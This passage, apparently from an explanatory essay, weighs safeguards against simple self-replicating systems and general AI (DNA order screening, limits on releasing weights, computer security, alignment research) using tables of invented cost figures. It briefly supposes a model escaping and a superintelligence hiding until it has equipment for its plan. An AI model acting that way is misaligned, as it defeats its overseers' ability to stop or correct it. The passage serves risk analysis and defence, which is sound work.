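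| Alignment research | Does nothing about replicators that people release | Makes dangerous aims less likely |
| Limits on releasing model weights | Keep powerful tools from some attackers | Make it easier to correct or withdraw a model |
| Computer security | Slows worms and protects dangerous information | Makes it harder to steal a model, or for a model to escape |

Companies that make DNA to order can screen orders for sequences from dangerous pathogens and check who the customer is. These checks matter because, as Sotos notes, scientists have already built a virus from pieces of DNA bought by mail. Screening works only if most suppliers take part, because an attacker can look for one that doesn't.

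Once a company publishes a model's weights (its trained parameters), it can't take them back or remove a fault from every copy. Limits on release therefore address both risks, but they keep useful models from honest researchers and defenders. They also do little if a developer in another country publishes an equally capable model. Barrett and Baum see a similar weakness in review boards for superintelligence research, which they compare with existing US reviews of risky biomedical research. A national board can't oversee projects abroad and may not know about secret ones.

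Computer security has fewer drawbacks, since few honest people benefit from insecure machines. But it can't stop a pathogen or protect people from a misaligned AI that they have willingly given power.

Securing laboratories and weapons would also help against both risks. Sotos adds that even a superintelligence might have to wait for supplies or equipment, giving people time to stop its plan, though it might hide until it had what it needed.

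Money may be better spent on the smaller risk, because a safeguard against it may remove more risk for the same price. The next table returns to the original example and uses invented effects for three ways of spending the same sum. The first cuts the risk from simple systems by 10%, the second cuts the risk from general AI by 1%, and the third cuts both by 2%.

| Next spending | Global catastrophes averted, in chances per million | Extinctions averted, in chances per million |
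|---|---|---|
| DNA screening and patching | 200 | 2 |
| Alignment research | 120 | 60 |
| Computer security | 280 | 120 |

Under these assumptions, general AI is six times as likely as simple self-propagating systems to cause a global catastrophe. Screening and patching still avert more catastrophes than alignment research does, because they remove a larger share of a smaller risk. If only extinction counts, alignment research does much better than screening and patching. Computer security does best whether we count all global catastrophes or only extinction, although it removes only a small share of each risk.

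The funding priority can change as spending rises. People tend to pay for the cheapest and most effective improvements first, so a second round of screening and patching might cut the remaining risk from simple systems by only 3%. That would avert 54 global catastrophes per million, fewer than half as many as a first round of alignment research. A sensible budget could therefore start with cheap protection against simple systems, even though they are the smaller risk, and then move on to alignment research.
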